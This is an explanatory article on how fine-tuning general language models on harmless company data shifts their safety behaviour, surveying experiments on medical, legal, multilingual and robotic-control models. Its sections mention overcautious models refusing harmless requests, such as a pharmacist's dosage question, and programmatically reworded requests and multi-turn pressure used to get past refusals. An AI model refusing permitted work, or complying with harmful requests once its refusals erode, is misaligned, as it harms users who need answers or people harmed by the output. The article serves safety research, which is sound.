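# Fine-tuning a general AI model on a firm's own domain data: changes in safety and responsibility for the result

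## What a firm changes when it fine-tunes a general model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained AI model on a smaller, specialised dataset. A hospital group might train a general language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on its own discharge letters, and a bank might use transcripts of customer calls. The training changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Those weights also hold the results of earlier safety work, such as the model's tendency to decline dangerous requests or indicate when it lacks an answer. The hospital wants only better discharge letters, but it would have to test the model to find out whether the training changed anything else. If a patient comes to harm, someone has to take responsibility for the model, which both the hospital and the original developer helped make.

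The developer trains and releases the original model, and the customising firm fine-tunes it on its own data and deploys the result. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses a wider term, "downstream developer", for anyone who modifies another party's model by fine-tuning it or building software around it. A developer is unlikely to have the staff or sector knowledge to adapt one model to dozens of trades, and it cannot predict every change that others will make. A customising firm knows its trade but may have too little access to the underlying model, or too little information about it, to find the risks that its own changes introduce. Statutes have their own names for these parties and do not all define the boundary between them in the same way.

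### The stages of training

The developer first pretrains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across billions of tokens of text. At this stage the model continues text fluently, but it is a poor assistant and may continue a harmful question with a harmful answer. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, give the kind of answer people prefer and behave safely. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence of further training. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, admit uncertainty and avoid harmful content. The "original model" that a firm starts from has been through all these stages.

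The firm fine-tunes the model after the developer's safety training. Nobody normally repeats the safety training afterwards, and the firm seldom could, because developers rarely publish the data they used for it. The firm's own dataset can be very small by comparison. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples.

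### What the training rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the commonest form, each example pairs an input with the answer the firm would like to see. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as maximising the log-probability of the target answers. Engineers usually turn the sign round and minimise the negative log-likelihood:

Loss = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, yₜ is the token at position t of the target answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to that token given the input and the preceding part of the answer. The sum runs over every token of every target answer in the dataset. A target token with a probability of 0.2 adds about 1.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms), while one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11. The training program changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over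 the whole dataset, often several times.

The sum includes only the firm's examples. It neither rewards nor penalises the model for still refusing a request for help with a poison, because no such request appears among the discharge letters. Two models that reproduce the letters equally well have the same loss, even if one has kept every refusal and the other has lost them all. Whether the refusals survive is a side effect of training for another purpose. The only thing that preserves them is that training starts from the original weights and usually does not change them much.

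How far fine-tuning moves the model depends on settings such as the size of each step and the number of passes through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observe that practitioners normally choose these settings by performance on held-out examples of the task. So safety can be missing from both the training formula and the choice among the resulting versions. A firm can correct for this by mixing safety examples into its data or by testing for safety before it picks a version, but it has to decide to do so.

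A less common method, reinforcement fine-tuning, replaces the target answers with scores. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The gap is much the same unless the grader also scores safety. OpenAI lists safety among the objectives customers can train for this way.

### LoRA, or training a small addition

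Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory and leaves the firm with a complete new copy of the model for each task. Many firms and most researchers with modest hardware use low-rank adaptation, LoRA, instead. A language model consists largely of big tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains an addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as W. Their shared narrow dimension is the rank, r, which the firm chooses. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values for one matrix as the rank multiplied by the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions. A 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16 therefore has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 trained values. The full matrix has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 values, so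 LoRA trains one value for every 128 in the original.

The savings grow with the size of the model. On GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only some of the matrices, which shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions need about 354 gigabytes, including one shared copy of the original model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

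Such a small addition may still change the model's general behaviour. Multiplying B by A and adding the product to W can change practically all of the 16.8 million entries, though only in patterns that a rank of 16 allows. Hu and colleagues also found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on the models they tried. If changing a fraction of a per cent of the parameters is enough to teach a model a new task, it could plausibly disturb an old one too.

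LoRA's addition to the weights, BA, starts at zero because B does, so the customised model is initially identical to the original, and subtracting BA after training restores the original. A firm that keeps the addition in a separate file can check the effect of fine-tuning by running the same safety questions with and without it. Full fine-tuning allows the same comparison only if the firm has kept a copy of the original model. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs less training data, while full fine-tuning has the potential for higher quality because it adjusts all the parameters.

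### Prompting, retrieval and access to the weights

A firm can also adapt a model without training it. In prompting, the firm writes instructions that accompany every request. In retrieval, a program searches the firm's documents and adds relevant passages to the request before the model answers. Microsoft gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly names an older model when a user asks which one it is running. The firm can put the right answer in the instructions, have a program insert it when the user asks, or fine-tune the model to give it. The first two methods leave the weights unchanged. They can still change the model's behaviour, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues mention retrieval alongside fine-tuning among the adaptations that may degrade safety, but the firm can undo the change by deleting the text. Fine-tuning changes the model used in every conversation, including those unrelated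 to the firm's subject.

The firm's responsibilities also depend on who holds the model's weights. An open-weight model has trained weights that others can download and modify. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that this does not make it open-source software, since the licence may restrict commercial use or fine-tuning. A firm that runs such a model on its own machines keeps its data in-house, but it also takes over securing the system, monitoring its use and guarding against inappropriate content.

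In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data to the developer or a cloud company, which trains the model on its own servers and keeps the weights. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI policy, describes customers updating a model this way without direct access to its parameters. The host can also add safety checks. Microsoft, for example, screens the uploaded data, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set level, and tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. The screening is of little use to a well-meaning firm, whose data contains nothing harmful. The test of the finished model is more useful, provided its questions resemble those the firm's own customers will ask.

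The two routes overlap, because cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models for their customers. The hosted route has narrowed in 2026. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027. A firm whose base model is retired has to start again from a different one, and what it learned about the safety of the old version may not apply to the new one. Microsoft, by contrast, opened reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to approved customers in May 2026.

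### The safety properties that can move

Safety drift is any measured change in safety behaviour, for better or worse, between the original model and the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to cause it. The term covers changes in several behaviours, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at another.

Researchers most often measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. They give it a list of dangerous questions and report either the share it declines (the refusal rate) or the share it carries out (the harmful-compliance rate, often called the attack success rate). The two rates don't always add up to 100%, because a model may respond to a question about self-harm by explaining the danger and suggesting sources of help, which is neither refusing nor complying. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe researchers moving towards counting such answers as safe.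 Most studies use a second model, called a judge model, to label the answers, because reading thousands of them takes a long time.

A model can also err by refusing harmless requests. A pharmacist who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller needs a number, and a model that refuses to give it is useless and could do harm. A firm that measured only how often a model refuses dangerous questions would give a perfect score to one that refused everything. XSTest, a public test set, includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

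Truthfulness includes both getting facts right and admitting uncertainty. A dataset of confident expert answers contains few examples of "I don't know", so a model trained on it may sound confident where the original model would have expressed uncertainty. The data can also introduce bias. If a lender trains a model on its past decisions, the model learns to reproduce any unfairness in them.

Fine-tuning on a firm's private records creates a confidentiality risk that the original model did not pose, because that model never saw them. The fine-tuned model's weights may contain pieces of the records, which a user could extract. If the firm uses retrieval instead, the records stay in a database, where it can control who reads them and delete them one by one. The firm has no comparable way to remove one patient's records from the weights.

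Finally, fine-tuning can weaken safety within the domain. A medical model should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and a legal model should say that a deadline depends on the jurisdiction. This kind of caution probably matters most to users of a specialised product, but a general set of test questions about weapons and fraud will not detect its loss.

### Why firms fine-tune, and how many do

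Firms usually fine-tune a general model to get better performance on specialised work, lower costs, faster responses or more control over data. Microsoft reports that CoStar, a property company, fine-tuned a small model from the French developer Mistral for home searches on its site Homes.com, because it was cheaper and faster than a frontier model at high volume. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, but cost and speed are common motives. Forrester's *the market is finally making fine tuned models happen*, an analysis by a market-research company, lists several firms that have trained open-weight models on their own material, including Thomson Reuters for law and tax, the legal-technology company Harvey for legal work, and the insurer Travelers for underwriting. Even so, Forrester calls the flow of such models "a relative trickle" across most enterprises.

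Fine-tuning was also a minority practice among the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production*. The interviews covered 20 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) that were already serving users or in pilot. Fourteen of the 20 used models as the developer supplied them. Five used supervised fine-tuning, two of them routinely and three only for certain business clients, where training data was available and the cost made sense. Four of those five also ran unmodified models alongside the fine-tuned ones. Teams that avoided fine-tuning complained of the effort and of having to pay for retraining whenever the underlying model changed.

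Surveys give somewhat higher figures. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, with 1,340 responses from late 2025, found that 57% of organisations did not fine-tune, which leaves at most 43% that did. Amplify Partners, an investment firm, found 41% in 2025, and a survey by DataTalks.Club, a community of data practitioners, found 29%. None of these surveys represents firms in general. Technology companies supplied 63% of LangChain's responses, and a hospital or an insurer may behave differently. A fair reading is that roughly a quarter to two-fifths of organisations that build with language models fine-tune them, and that fine-tuned models are used for a smaller share of the work.

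The supply of open-weight models is growing fast. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public library of them, counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face figure of 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. Many of these are compressed copies or hobby projects, so the count is a poor measure of how many companies have put a fine-tuned model in front of customers. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, based on a survey of 1,494 developers in May 2026, gives a better indication, though it covers all open models, fine-tuned or not. Of the developers who used open models, 51% had them in production, against 63% for closed models. Their main difficulties with open models were deployment, maintenance and infrastructure,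 which a hosted service would otherwise handle.

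## Controlled experiments with harmless training data

Researchers can measure how fine-tuning affects a model's safety by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after training it on data with no harmful content. If nothing else has changed, the training caused any difference in the results.

Both tests must use the same judge model and the same system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request), because a change in either can shift the score. The score can also vary by chance. Models normally pick each word partly at random. Experimenters can switch this off, but the training program also shuffles the examples, so two runs on identical data can produce models that behave slightly differently. A researcher who trains only one copy cannot tell a small effect from this random variation.

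### The first results

Much of the later work builds on an experiment from October 2023. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two leading models of the time on Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service. The other model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters.

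Their test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. The harmful-compliance rates below count only the answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
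| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Llama-2 gave one fully harmful answer out of 330 before training on Alpaca and 53 after. GPT-3.5 Turbo has two starting rates because Qi and colleagues tested it with each dataset's own system prompt, both before and after training. They trained Llama-2 with Meta's recommended settings, so careless training does not explain the increase.

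In every run with harmless data, the models became more compliant with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with most others. Qi and colleagues suspect that the developers' safety training covered these categories less well, but they could not check this. A bank that fine-tunes a model has particular reason to worry about fraud.

### Differences between models and subjects

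Later experiments cover more models and more subjects, and their results vary widely. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and undoing safety drift. They tested it by fine-tuning four open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on up to five kinds of harmless data: school mathematics, computer code, Dolly, medicine and law. Every run used LoRA with the same settings and made one pass through the data. The table gives each original model's refusal rate, averaged over seven sets of harmful requests, and the change in percentage points after training.

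| Model | Original | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused fewer harmful requests than their originals, and one showed no change. The refusal rate fell by more than 15 percentage points in eleven models and by less than 6 in the other four. Seth and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the four smaller drops may be noise. The worst case was Llama-3.2-3B, which refused 78.1% of harmful requests before it was trained on code and 13.6% afterwards. Training on the same code barely changed Qwen3-4B's refusal rate.

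These averages combine very different results from the individual test sets. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another, perhaps partly because the scoring method for the second set recognises refusals only by their opening words. The size of each loss is therefore less certain than the general direction.

Other experiments also used Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a rough check. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned it with ordinary LoRA on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The fine-tuned model carried out between 33% and 38% of the harmful requests in three test sets. They give no starting rate for this run, but the same model started at 7% in another run, whose training data they do not name. If it also started at 7% here, fine-tuning on the medical questions increased harmful compliance about five-fold.

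This fits the medical result from Seth and colleagues, but the two experiments had different results for mathematics. Seth and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2.8 points after training on school maths problems, by far the smallest of its five losses. Asif and Amiri trained the same model on maths problems and measured harmful compliance of 34% to 39%, practically the same as after the medical questions.

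In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on Alpaca and on small datasets about law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering. They tested the models with harmful requests that a program had reworded to get past refusals. The original model complied with 18.8% of these on average over three rewording methods. The rate rose to 20.0% after the engineering data, 20.4% after Alpaca, and 21.7% after the legal data, the same as after the cybersecurity data.

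These changes are small. All the rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each method was tested on 80 requests. If so, the legal data produced seven extra harmful answers in 240. Seth and colleagues, by contrast, recorded a drop of 28.4 points for the same model after legal training. Pandey and colleagues had only 500 legal examples and stopped each run once the loss fell to a fixed level, so their training may have changed the model less. The two teams also used different test requests, and either difference could explain the gap.

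A firm therefore can't determine its risk from a table of results by sector. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent for these Llama models, but its size depends on the particular dataset, the training settings and the test.

### Features of the dataset

Pandey and colleagues also looked for features of a dataset that would predict the damage. For contrast, they added two datasets of harmful questions with harmful answers. Fine-tuning on these led the model to comply with 42.5% and 61.7% of the test requests. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely various features of the six datasets tracked the compliance rates. This correlation runs from −1 (the rankings are exactly reversed) to 1 (the rankings are identical).

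Compliance was higher after training on longer answers (0.71), on more toxic language in the questions (0.71) or answers (0.70), and on questions with a more varied vocabulary (0.61). It was lower where the answers had a more varied vocabulary (−0.71) or the questions had a more positive tone (−0.66). Compliance was unrelated to how closely an answer matched its question in meaning (0.04) and had no clear link with reading difficulty.

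These correlations are weak evidence about harmless data. The two harmful datasets produced by far the highest compliance and probably also contain the most toxic language, so they could account for much of the pattern. The effective sample is also small. Pandey and colleagues give a p-value of about 0.0009 for answer length, which matches a calculation with 18 data points, one for each combination of dataset and rewording method. But each dataset has only one average answer length, so there are only six independent points. With six, the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.11, and chance could easily produce it. Their analysis attributing most of the effect of toxic questions to changes in the model's internal representations relies on the same six datasets.

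The form of the answers in the training data may be a more useful guide to how fine-tuning will affect safety. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) took a version of Llama-2-7B with no safety training and trained it on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals. They then fine-tuned copies on three harmless tasks. The copy trained to solve maths problems step by step complied with 66.0% of harmful requests, and the one trained to write code complied with 46.4%. The copy trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative complied with only 6.2%.

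All three copies started from the same model and used the same training settings, so the data must explain most of the difference. But the tasks differ in both subject and format, and Alssum and colleagues did not test the two separately. A low rate could mean that the labelling model still refuses harmful requests, or that training on one-word answers stopped it from writing out harmful instructions. Either would be acceptable for a firm that only uses the model to sort incoming messages.

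The high rates for maths and code probably overstate the risk for a commercial model. A developer's safety training is much more extensive than 10,000 examples and is likely to be harder to undo. This may also be why training on maths weakened safety so much here and so little in the SafeTune runs.

### The language of the data and of the test

Many firms serve customers in several languages, but most safety tests are in English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how the language of the training data affects safety when the content stays the same. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 harmless questions and answers modelled on Dolly, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on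 each version. Counting repeats and variations in the settings, they compared 357 models. They trained three copies for each combination and averaged the results, so their figures are less affected by chance than those from single runs.

The researchers tested each model on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers reviewed the translations.

Gemma-3-1B, the most sensitive model, complied with 30.2% of the English requests before fine-tuning, 65.5% when trained on the English data, and 76.8% when trained on the Hindi version of the same data. Llama-3.2-1B's compliance rate rose from 34.5% to 38.4% with the English data and to 50.5% with the Hindi data. For Llama, translating the data affected safety more than fine-tuning on the English version did.

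Training the larger Gemma-3-4B in English hardly changed its behaviour on English requests, and training it in other languages generally made it comply with fewer of them. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the original model had. A firm in Brazil or Portugal that relied on the standard English test would have concluded that its model was as safe as before, or safer. More generally, in two-thirds of cases, a model tested in the language of its training data showed a larger rise in compliance than the English-trained version did in English.

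Some models complied with fewer harmful requests after training. Qwen3-0.6B complied with 83.2% of the English requests before training, 69.8% after English training and 36.5% after Hindi training. This is unlikely to be a real gain in safety, because the model also answered fewer harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general abilities had started to break down. The larger Qwen models, at 8 and 14 billion parameters, also complied less after English and Hindi training, while Llama-3.1-8B complied more in English.

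Here too the experiments conflict. Seth and colleagues found that training on Dolly cut the refusal rate of Qwen3-4B by 31.1 points and that of Gemma-3-4B by 26.4. In their multilingual experiment, Hawkins and colleagues trained the same two models on English data modelled on Dolly, and saw almost no change in Gemma-3-4B and mostly lower compliance in the Qwen family. The test requests were different, which may be part of the reason. The training data also differed, since people wrote Dolly's answers and a safety-trained model wrote those in the multilingual experiment. Answers from such a model plausibly do less damage, but neither team tested this.

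Translation quality limits what the multilingual results can show for some languages. Reviewers judged 17% of the Irish training examples they sampled to be inaccurate, compared with 2% or less for every other language, so the Irish results may reflect bad data more than the language itself.

### Training settings

The same data can do more or less damage depending on the training settings. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples averaged for each change. Qi and colleagues repeated their Alpaca run on Llama-2 with a learning rate two and a half times the recommended one and with batches of 16, 32 and 64 examples instead of 128. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. They suggest this is because larger and less stable changes push the model further from its original behaviour.

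Another LoRA setting, the scaling factor, has a similar effect. The program multiplies the trained addition, BA, by this factor before adding it to the original weights. Hawkins and colleagues used a factor of 8 in their main experiment and repeated part of it with a factor of 2. With English data and requests, Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose from 30.2% to 44.1% at the lower factor and to 65.5% at the higher one. The rise at the lower factor was less than half as large, but still substantial.

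Settings do not explain the differences between experiments, though. Alssum and colleagues used a factor of only 0.5 and still measured 66.0% compliance after maths training. They made three passes through the data instead of one, but their model's lighter safety training probably matters more.

Qi and colleagues found that more passes over the training data (epochs) did not necessarily increase harmful compliance, and Hawkins and colleagues saw little change in most English tests when they went from one pass to three. Most of the drift had evidently happened in the first pass. At five passes, compliance often dropped to zero, but only because the models could no longer answer most prompts sensibly. A firm that measured only harmful compliance would have mistaken these broken models for safe ones.

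Stopping training at a different point can also change how safe the model is. Pandey and colleagues saved versions of their models every 50 steps and tested each one. Vulnerability rose and fell between versions with little consistent trend, so two versions from the same run may differ in safety even if they perform the task equally well.

### Gains on the task alongside losses in safety

A firm that checks only whether the model has improved at its job is unlikely to notice these changes in safety. Pandey and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on harmless data scored within 0.2 points of the original model's 68.0% on a standard test of general knowledge. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between changes in knowledge and changes in compliance with harmful requests. In some models both rose, while in others one rose and the other fell.

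Seth and colleagues give two examples that are closer to what a firm would build. In the first, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors to produce a clinical assistant. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. Its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal drugs.

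The second example is an assistant for assessing credit risk, which Seth and colleagues trained on 1,035 loan decisions. The quality score for its decisions rose from 0.341 to 0.524, while its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. A firm might well have accepted that trade-off. But on prompts that invited unfair lending, the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to none.

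This second result needs caution because the percentages are consistent with a test of just 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to zero and biased answers rose from 16 to 23. The original model already gave many biased answers, so fine-tuning made an existing fault worse. Past loan decisions may also be unfair, in which case the training data would not count as harmless here. Even so, the test written for lending showed a much more serious problem than the general test, which showed a drop of four points.

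### How far the results carry over to firms

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, is the only closed model in these experiments. The others are open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Many firms fine-tune models of this size because they are cheap to run, so the results apply fairly directly to those firms. The results are a poor guide to current frontier models, which are far more capable and have had different safety training. Larger size may offer some protection, since Hawkins and colleagues saw smaller shifts in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters than in those of about 1 billion. But Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the SafeTune runs, lost 39.9 points after training on Dolly. Outside researchers can fine-tune a closed model only through its developer's service or a cloud partner's, and OpenAI's decision to close self-service fine-tuning to new organisations makes independent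 tests harder.

The training data is another weak point. Exam questions, film reviews and general instructions are convenient because anyone can download them and repeat the experiment, but they differ from a company's own records. Those records may be repetitive, follow a house style, and include personal details from customers' messages, which carry their own risks. They may also contain examples of staff declining requests, which could help preserve refusals. The consultations and loan decisions are the closest to company data here, but both come from one team that trained a single model on each.

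Nearly all the test requests concern general harms such as weapons, drugs and fraud, and software does most of the scoring. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines how far such automatic scores can be trusted after multilingual fine-tuning. The tests also mostly consist of single requests. Seth and colleagues did not try to overcome a refusal over several turns of conversation, although customers of a deployed chatbot can.

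## Comparisons of released medical and legal models with their originals

Instead of training their own models, researchers can test the many fine-tuned ones that companies, universities and hobbyists publish. They collect models fine-tuned for medicine or law, identify the original model behind each one, give both the same requests, and score the responses for safety. The difference between the two scores is the pair's safety drift. People can download and use these fine-tuned models, whose makers chose the data and settings for a practical purpose.

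These comparisons are limited because the researchers did not control the training. Two published medical models may differ in their data, settings, number of training stages and whether the maker mixed in safety examples, and the maker may not have disclosed any of this. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used a judge model to read the public description pages of 1,298 small fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. Only 362 pages (28%) named the training data, and 147 (11%) mentioned any safety aim or measure. Some of those 147 may describe removing safeguards. They had already discarded pages without certain keywords about fine-tuning and safety, so documentation of such models across Hugging Face is probably worse.

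A paired comparison can therefore show that a medical model is less safe than its original, but it can seldom show why.

### One model, several verdicts

In the broadest comparison, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal ones. They added open-weight models fine-tuned under controlled conditions, which partly makes up for the missing information about the published models. They ran both general safety tests and domain-specific tests.

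Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety. The changes varied from model to model, and models often improved on some tests and got worse on others.

This makes it hard to say whether fine-tuning has made a model "safer" or "less safe". A legal model might refuse more requests for help with fraud but state more filing deadlines with false confidence, and a firm that tested for only one change would miss the other. Some of the disagreement may also come from faults in the tests, which can score the same behaviour differently.

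Safety assessments typically cover only the original model, and Khan and colleagues object that this assumes its safety will survive fine-tuning. A firm can't rely on starting from a safer model to offset any loss when the size and direction of the change are unpredictable. Khan and colleagues conclude that someone has to test the model again after fine-tuning, under conditions similar to those in which people will use it. Seth and colleagues likewise advise measuring drift in each deployed model.

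### Fourteen medical models in control of a robot

A smaller study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), shows how much medical models can differ from one another. It tested language models as the decision-making part of a hospital robot. In a simulated room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, the model received an instruction and could respond with any of 11 actions, such as picking up an object, switching a machine on or off, or deleting data.

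The test has 270 harmful instructions in nine categories. They include ignoring an emergency alarm, giving one patient another patient's medicine, and showing someone's health records on the television. The judge model, GPT-5.4, checked each response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses in which the judge found at least one breach.

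Fourteen of the 72 models in the study were medical models that Nakao and Takemoto could pair with a general-purpose original. The medical version had a lower violation rate in seven pairs. On average, the rate was 3.4 percentage points lower after medical training (p = 0.451). If medical training made no difference overall, a result at least this extreme would occur by chance about 45% of the time.

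The average combines model families whose violation rates changed in different directions. The UltraMedical models, fine-tuned from Llama 3 and 3.1, consistently had lower violation rates than their originals. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher ones. Google's MedGemma had more violations than the original at 4 billion parameters and fewer at 27 billion.

Nakao and Takemoto suggest that training on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions, which may make it less likely to refuse requests. That could explain why some model families got worse, but it doesn't explain UltraMedical's result. The study did not compare training methods to find out what UltraMedical's makers did differently.

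Fourteen pairs are also too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. In a test that counts only whether safety rose or fell in each pair, at least 12 of the 14 would have to change in the same direction for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The pairs are also not fully independent, because several come from the same makers. Many of the originals were already so unsafe that fine-tuning could not make them much worse. Five of the six medical families include models built on Llama, and Llama models in this study had an average violation rate of 80.7%, meaning they carried out about four in five harmful instructions.

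One result raises doubts about the score. Nakao and Takemoto retested the 17 models with the highest violation rates, with a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly. The smaller MedGemma then refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, yet the judge still marked at least 71.9% of every model's responses to the harmful ones as violations. It seems unlikely that a model would refuse nearly all the harmless instructions and carry out most of the harmful ones, so the judge may have counted some refusals or muddled answers as violations. The researchers checked 45 of its decisions by hand and found them broadly reasonable, but that is a small sample for 72 models.

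In this study, the choice of original appears to affect violation rates more than medical training does. Rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1% across the 72 models, with a median of 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Among the open-weight models, newer and larger ones had lower rates. Hospitals often need open-weight models because privacy rules can make it hard to send patient data to an outside company. The published medical models in the study are based on originals released in 2024 and early 2025, so a hospital that adopts one also adopts the safety training of that period.

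### Medical models in longer conversations

Each instruction to the robot began a new session, so the test could not show how a model behaves when someone keeps pressing it. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in Japanese. They used language models to write conversations that each violate one of 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, and selected 2,345 for the test. Each conversation has three turns and moves from a fairly innocent question towards an unethical request. Two judge models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the two scores.

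The 22 models included II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B-Preview, which the developer Intelligent Internet fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Both scored lower than their originals.

| Size | Qwen3 original | II-Medical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

Medical training reduced the larger model's safety more than the smaller model's. Despite having 24 billion more parameters, the larger model ended up less safe than the small original.

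Random scoring errors probably don't explain these differences. Three people scored 327 of the answers, and their scores differed from the judge models' by 1.51 points on average. An error that large would hide the effect in a single answer, but each model gave about 7,000 answers, so random errors should largely cancel out. A consistent bias would remain. For example, if the judge models gave lower scores to II-Medical's writing style, its average could fall without any change in safety.

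Liu and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning in general may weaken safety, but their support for this is thin. They compared only two medical models, both from one developer and based on Qwen3, with their originals. They also tested four other medical models, two from the MedGemma family and two called HuatuoGPT-o1, without comparing them with their originals. These scored low too. To check whether poor Japanese explained the low scores, the researchers ran all six medical models on an equivalent English test, and all six did worse. II-Medical-8B avoided seriously harmful answers in 14.7% of the Japanese conversations and 8.0% of the English ones. Language is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low scores, but the test doesn't show that medical training caused them, because Liu and colleagues report no English results for the originals.

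The medical models also tended to do worse than general models of similar size on 287 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. The training may have damaged their abilities more broadly, including their safety. The 2,048-token limit on answers may also have lowered scores, since some of the models are trained to reason at length before answering.

Across the models, the median safety score fell during the conversations from about 9.5 on the first answer to 5.5 on the third. II-Medical and the smaller HuatuoGPT-o1 scored below 4.0 by the third answer. A hospital that tested such a model only with single questions would miss much of the problem.

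### A wider sample of published models

Han and Takahashi tested 20 published derivatives of four Llama and Qwen models on 15 sets of questions. Most of the derivatives were for writing code, calling other software or following instructions, which are common business uses, and none was a medical or legal model. The table gives the average change from the original, in points out of 100, and a negative number always means a worse result. "Harmless requests" measures whether the model answers harmless requests when it should.

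| Original | Derivatives | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
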